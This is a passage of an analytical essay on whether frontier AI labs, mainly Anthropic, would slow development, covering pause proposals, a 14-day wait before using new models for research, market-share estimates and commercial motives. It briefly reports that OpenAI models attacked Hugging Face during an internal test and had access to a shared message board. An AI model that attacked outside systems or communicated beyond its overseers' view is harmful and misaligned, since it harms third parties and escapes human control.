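Anthropic has repeatedly said it would slow down if others did, which broadly fits the two-lab example. In February 2026 it dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said stopping training while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic supported a pause, but only if several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under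 the same conditions.

They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen the incentive to race, because a better model would also speed up work on the next one. Suppose a leader's research goes twice as fast with its own model's help, and a rival's goes one and a half times as fast with a weaker one. The leader's lead would then grow each year by six months' worth of progress at the old pace, whereas leads have so far tended to shrink.

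Anthropic seems to make the same calculation in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's core plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what executives believe, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. But it would be odd for a company to tell investors this if it expected to stop pursuing the plan.

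In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post about the letter, describes a debate over when slowing down would be wise and whether it makes sense to prepare for it now. The discussion became more urgent after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. People learned only after the attack that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board.

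### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei cited that incident and the growing speed of AI research as his reasons for wanting to slow down. He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

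The second step is legally awkward, as Amodei acknowledged. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, as the labs would be doing. Government involvement could make the agreement lawful and enforceable, and the example suggests it would need to be enforceable.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This is weak evidence of a change of heart, because a lab gives up very little by endorsing a collective slowdown. Every player in a prisoner's dilemma would endorse such an agreement, including those who planned to break it.

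In November, Amodei proposed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

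This time Anthropic also accepted some delays on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving its successors. Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

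The estimates from OpenRouter give a rough idea of why Anthropic chose a shorter wait for itself. The table shows the market share of a lab that starts level with two rivals and then permanently trails them by the length of the delay.

| Delay behind rivals | Share of the market |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| 14 days | 25% |
| Six weeks | 21% |
| 60 days | 19% |
| 90 days | 16% |

These figures overstate how much Anthropic loses by waiting 14 days, because it can sell a new model during the wait and continue its research with older ones. They also describe customers who switch unusually easily. But they suggest that a lab that waited 90 days alone might lose two-fifths of its share, while if the whole industry waited 90 days, the lab's position against other frontier labs would not change. Delaying pre-training by six weeks was probably a much bigger sacrifice than the 14-day rule.

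Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is proposing to slow to 85. The waits would add twelve weeks in total if six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, an assumption Häggström considers optimistic. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. His defenders could add that it tests whether such a rule can work. Even so, 14 days seems too short for researchers to learn much about a model that might be dangerous.

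### Is slowing down good for business?

Even before June 2026, David Sacks, the White House adviser, had accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, Nolan reports. The charge is plausible for the testing and auditing rules in Amodei's November plan, because such rules cost small developers proportionally more. It is less plausible for the plan's speed limit, because having to wait before using a new model for research most sets back the lab whose models are best at research, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

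Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's call came from the company that was winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion of revenue. A leader has an obvious interest in freezing everyone's position. But Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling against OpenAI in the same months, and a struggling lab would also benefit if its rivals slowed down. Anthropic would have had a commercial reason for the call whether it was winning or losing, so we can infer little about its motives from the timing.

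Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, believes the concern about safety is sincere but also convenient. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he argues that models have improved so quickly that several gaps have opened up, including one between what models can do and what people use them for. A slower pace would give the labs time to close these gaps by building better products around their existing models and finding more customers, without having to replace those models every few months.

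Other companies could also use the time. Thompson once expected the labs to earn high profits because their models work best with their own harnesses. He has become less sure since building a harness himself, with difficulty, and since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that the company's Copilot would use one that works with many labs' models. If Microsoft improved this harness while the frontier moved slowly, the labs might have less control over their customers at the end of the slowdown than at the start.

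*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. That makes sense for a company about to sell shares, since investors would like research costs to fall. But Anthropic's computing contracts limit how much it could save by slowing down.

Slowing down may also lose the labs business. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some startups that buy the labs' models. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day it announced the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests shareholders didn't expect the wait to do the company serious harm.

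### Keeping the best models in-house

A lab can also slow the spread of its technology by not selling it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the three options that staff were debating: keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

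Keeping a model internal has commercial advantages. Rivals can't distil it or use it to speed up their own research, and the lab can use its chips for other work. If the model also helps the lab build its successor sooner, the gain could be large. Zhang and colleagues calculate that when a lab moves ahead of equal rivals by 0.3 on the paper's capability scale, about three and a half months of progress, its market share rises from 27% to 46%.

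However, a lab can usually sell a model and use it for research at the same time. So withholding the model helps the lab commercially only by keeping it from rivals and saving on inference, and the lab has to weigh those gains against months of lost sales. As long as followers need most of a year to match a new model, selling it will often be more profitable. Withholding it would make more sense commercially if followers could copy it within weeks, or if it was so good at research that rivals would catch up by using it.

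The second option, narrower products, could offer most of the advantages of both. A lab might sell finished drug designs or security repairs without letting customers question the model directly. It would reveal much less for rivals to copy and might charge more, but it would also compete with some of its own customers.

Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. And if a lab keeps using a withheld model to build the next one, outsiders see fewer releases while development inside the lab speeds up. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to this internal research, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than a paused release would be.

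### What would separate the motives?

Most of what the labs have done so far fits both a commercial motive and a concern for safety, but some behaviour would be harder to reconcile with both.

| What to look for | If profit matters most | If safety matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A lab that has clearly fallen behind | It wants to catch up before anyone slows down | It still supports a slowdown |
| Models withheld from customers | The lab uses them freely in its own research | It limits its own use as well |
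| Rules for open models | They cover cheap rivals of the lab's products | They cover only models with dangerous abilities |
| Staff and chips freed by a delay | They go to products and sales | They go to safety and security |
| Prices during a shared slowdown | Labs stop undercutting each other | Labs compete on price as before |

Anthropic's behaviour gives the safety explanation some support on the second and fourth tests. It has limited its own use of new models, though only briefly. Amodei also says that delaying pre-training let the company move people into security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That figure comes from Anthropic and could include many trivial problems. The outside evaluators now working inside the company can better check where the staff and computing power went.

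Amodei's opposition to banning American businesses from using Chinese open models also counts in Anthropic's favour. The first test is the hardest, and no lab has clearly faced it yet. A lab could pass it by keeping its waiting period while a rival without one took its customers. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. But a lab that gives up part of a lead is still ahead, or at least close, and hasn't had to choose between its principles and its survival.

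The labs' motives for a slowdown are probably mixed. A manager who sincerely fears an accident may also notice that a slower pace would please investors. For the public, these motives matter less than whether the labs would keep to a slowdown once it became expensive. Their commercial interests are a reason to expect that they would need outside enforcement.

### Can a brief lead buy a lasting one?

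Even if no model stays profitable for long, a lab could use what it earns now to stay ahead later. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a finished model from the capability, such as data, methods and infrastructure, that a developer carries into its next models. The value of a finished model falls by about 96% a year. When a lab's own release puts it ahead, its lead over other leading developers shrinks more slowly, by about 40% to 50% a year, though this estimate is quite uncertain. Big technology companies write off their servers even more slowly, by the equivalent of 24% to 28% a year.

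At those rates, $100 spent on a model would be worth almost nothing after three years, while $100 spent on research capability would be worth $12 to $22 and $100 of servers would be worth $37 to $43. The server figure is probably too high, since AI chips may become obsolete sooner than the companies' accounts assume. Still, a lab that wanted to turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage would do better to buy computing power than to train one more model and rely on it.

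That wouldn't be enough on its own. A lab whose lead came from its research capability would have to rebuild nearly half of that lead every year, while its rivals were spending too. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its right to use those chips ends when its contracts do. Higher pay can attract researchers, but they can still leave, and if rich labs bid against each other for the same people, the profits go to the researchers.

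OpenRouter's data are somewhat more encouraging for a leading lab. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue there in 106 of 116 weeks, although none of its individual models stayed on top for long. Zhang and colleagues also found that when a release put a developer ahead, its gain in revenue showed no measurable decline over the following year. So far, a lab has been able to hold its commercial position for two years by repeatedly releasing new models. This is a lasting advantage of a kind, but it depends on the lab continuing to pay for their development.

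The money can come from investors instead of from selling models. Mowshowitz calculates that by October, before the November share sale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash therefore came overwhelmingly from investors who expect its lead to continue.

A leading lab's political influence could last longer than the chips. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay, and by November a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. His essay may not have caused that, since the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people. But policymakers are more likely to listen to a company at the frontier than to a former leader, and rules written while it is influential could remain in force after its models have become ordinary.

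A few people would control much of that influence. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to guide it. If the company's lead disappeared, public shareholders would bear most of the loss, but the founders would still decide how to use its remaining money and computing power.
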